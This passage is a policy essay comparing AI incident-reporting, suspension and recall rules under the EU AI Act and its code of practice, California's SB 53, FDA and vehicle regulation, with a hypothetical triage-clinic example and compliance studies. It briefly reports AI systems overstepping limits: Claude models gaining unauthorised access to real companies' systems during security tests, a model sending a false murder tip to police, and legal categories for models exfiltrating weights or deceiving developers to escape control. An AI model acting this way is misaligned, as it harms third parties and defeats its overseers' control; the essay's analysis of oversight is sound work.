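Under either set of rules, reports cover the harm an AI causes but not how much harm would have occurred without it. Suppose one in ten of the emergencies the clinics' AI misses leads to serious harm, and each of these cases is reportable. The supplier would file about 37 reports a year. The nurses would have caused about 73 such cases, but nobody would have had to report those as AI incidents. A regulator that saw only the 37 reports could easily conclude that the AI was making patients less safe.

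Measure 9.3 of the code sets deadlines for the most advanced models, counted from the day that the company learns its model was involved:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company's control.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

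The first report can leave out the root cause. The company then updates it at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The deadline for the first report starts when the company learns of the incident, so a company that looked less carefully for incidents would have longer to report. Measure 9.1 partly deals with this by requiring companies to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

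California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers only a catastrophe, a death or injury resulting from stolen weights or loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

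The two sets of rules can therefore treat the same event differently. When Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during the security tests described earlier, Anthropic might have had five days to report a cybersecurity breach under the code, but it probably had nothing to report under SB 53, since nobody was hurt. The false murder tip that another Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police probably wouldn't have to be reported under either.

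American rules for physical products are older and simpler. A medical device manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. The limit is 5 working days if the manufacturer has to act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within 10 working days, but doctors' offices are exempt. If the clinics counted as doctors' offices, they would have no legal duty to report a missed heart attack to anyone, even though they would be the first to learn of it.

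### Who has to stop, and who can make them

Article 26 of the AI Act requires users to suspend a system when its risk exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose, a test taken from EU product safety law. This duty is unusual because most rules leave the decision to the supplier or the regulator. The article doesn't cover what would replace the system.

That could do harm in the bad winter described earlier, when the AI missed 20 emergencies per 100,000 messages and the nurses would have missed 40. If the clinics judged that rate unacceptable and suspended the AI for three weeks, they would miss about 84 emergencies instead of 42. A sensible reading of "reasonable and acceptable" would take the nurses' record into account, but a cautious lawyer might advise the clinics to suspend the AI anyway.

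Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a breach must require the supplier to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the supplier does not act, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system itself. Article 82 also lets the authority demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

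These powers are too slow to be the main defence against a bad update. Suppose the supplier took the full 15 days to report the update that raised the clinics' misses from one a day to four, and the authority took its full 7 days to respond, then gave the supplier 15 working days to fix the fault. By the end, 43 days would have passed and the clinics would have missed about 130 additional emergencies. The duties to correct or suspend the system immediately matter much more, but they depend on the supplier and the clinics admitting that something is wrong.

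The AI Office, rather than national authorities, oversees many systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these systems can ask the Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to reply. The Office can order corrective measures and charge a company that ignores them up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

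Developers that have signed the code must also decide for themselves whether a deployment is still justified. Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. The same applies when the company can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. The company writes the criteria and decides whether the model meets them, but the Commission can challenge the result.

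California's SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives nobody the power to withdraw a model. If a framework commits the company to withdrawing a model under certain conditions, the attorney general can enforce that commitment, whereas a company can usually drop a voluntary promise. The company can still weaken the framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

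Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, has a clearer rule for stopping, but only for federal agencies. The rule covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that doesn't follow them must safely stop using the AI.

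The rule is easy to check because it depends on what the agency does, not on how well the AI performs. An agency could therefore follow every practice and still keep a poorly performing system running. Its chief AI officer can also waive a practice by determining in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical work.

The FDA can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a medical device, and then to recall it, if the device would probably cause serious harm or death. It rarely needs to, because manufacturers usually recall devices themselves. NHTSA can order a recall of cars if it establishes that they have a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk.

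States can move faster because driverless cars need a permit to operate. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public, and the company then has to show it has solved the problem. To order a recall, the regulator has to prove its case first. This explains how the state could bar Waymo from freeways within a week of the first incident, while NHTSA was still asking whether a recall from the previous year had worked.

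The US government has no comparable power designed for AI models, which is partly why it used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Three proposals in Congress would change that, but none had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

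The proposals differ in how much they would require before and after a model's release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers of advanced models get approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. This draft comes closest to continuous government monitoring, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

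### Fixed standards and comparisons

None of these regimes requires the clinics to measure how well their nurses would do the work today. Most of them set a fixed standard, such as the AI Act's requirements or NHTSA's test of unreasonable risk. When European rules involve comparing a model with others, the comparison usually reduces a company's duties. Under the code, for example, a company does not have to give outside evaluators access to a model that is similarly safe to one it has already assessed.

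SB 53 uses comparison more carefully. It defines a catastrophic risk in absolute terms as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook to show that its model adds little danger, but not to a competitor's model. Excluding comparisons with other models prevents the gradual slide in standards described earlier.

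Of the regulators, the FDA comes closest to weighing a product against its alternatives. Most AI devices reach the market after their makers show that they are at least as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. Under FDA guidance from 2016, staff should consider what alternatives patients would have before acting against a device. Such a comparison can also count against a product, as it did with the drug terfenadine. But makers have to compare their device with a similar one only once, and it can stay on sale for years after much better ones arrive.

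Vehicle regulators are moving towards a standard that compares automated vehicles with an idealised human driver. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving and sent it to its parent forum for a vote. Under the draft, manufacturers would have to make a safety case, monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities. The vehicles would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 describes its safety standard in nearly the same words. An existing UN regulation, No. 157, already requires manufacturers to monitor narrower systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways.

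A careful driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver Waymo uses, and it doesn't become easier to meet if ordinary drivers get worse. But nobody can count a careful driver's crashes, so engineers have to model what such a driver would have done in each situation, and they may disagree.

Regulators have good reasons to prefer fixed standards. An authority can test a system against a written requirement without having every clinic withhold the system from some cases for comparison, and a supplier can't pass by choosing a weak alternative to compare against. But a regulator that doesn't know how well the alternative works can remove a system that was saving lives, or leave one in place after something better has arrived. The Commission could fix part of this with little extra work, because it already has to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.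 It could use the template to ask suppliers how well the work would be done without their system and when somebody last measured this.

### Evidence of compliance

Most of the evidence on whether companies monitor their AI systems comes from medicine. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) covers the FDA's public documents on 692 AI devices that the agency authorised between 1995 and 2023. The documents for 9.0% of the devices, or about 62, included a prospective study for surveillance after the device went on sale.

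The makers of the other 630 devices were not necessarily breaking the law. The FDA doesn't require such a study for most devices, and a company might monitor its product without saying so in a public summary. The figure is therefore better evidence of how little the rules require, and how little outsiders can see, than of how often companies break them.

In September 2025, thirty years after the first devices in the review reached the market, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It wanted to know which indicators people use, what triggers a closer look and how organisations respond when performance falls. The agency said the request was not a proposal, so it created no new duties.

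Data on recalls suggest that problems often appear soon after release. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues, searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices that the agency had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were also more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

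The early recalls are less alarming than they look, for two reasons. The FDA uses "recall" for corrections as well as removals, so many of these devices probably stayed in use after a software update. The FDA had also authorised many of the devices only recently, so any recall of those had to come early. Even so, a manufacturer that waited a year to begin monitoring would have missed a large share of the problems.

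Incident reports are a poor guide to how often AI devices fail. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues searched the FDA's database for reports about 823 AI devices the agency had cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports, nearly all about a handful of products. The other devices probably went wrong more often than the reports suggest. The reporting system was designed for malfunctions, such as a pump that stops. An AI that has always missed one emergency in ten has not malfunctioned in that sense, and a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't produce a single event to report.

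One of the few direct tests of compliance outside medicine concerns a New York City law that requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias every year and to publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. The law lets employers judge whether their software is covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. The AI Act reduces this difficulty for regulators by requiring many of the suppliers that claim an exemption from its high-risk category to register the system in an EU database.

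Outsiders have almost no data on incidents involving the most advanced models. Under the code, companies report incidents to the AI Office, not to the public. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports it receives. If the first summary lists no critical incidents, the law's narrow definition of the term may be part of the reason.
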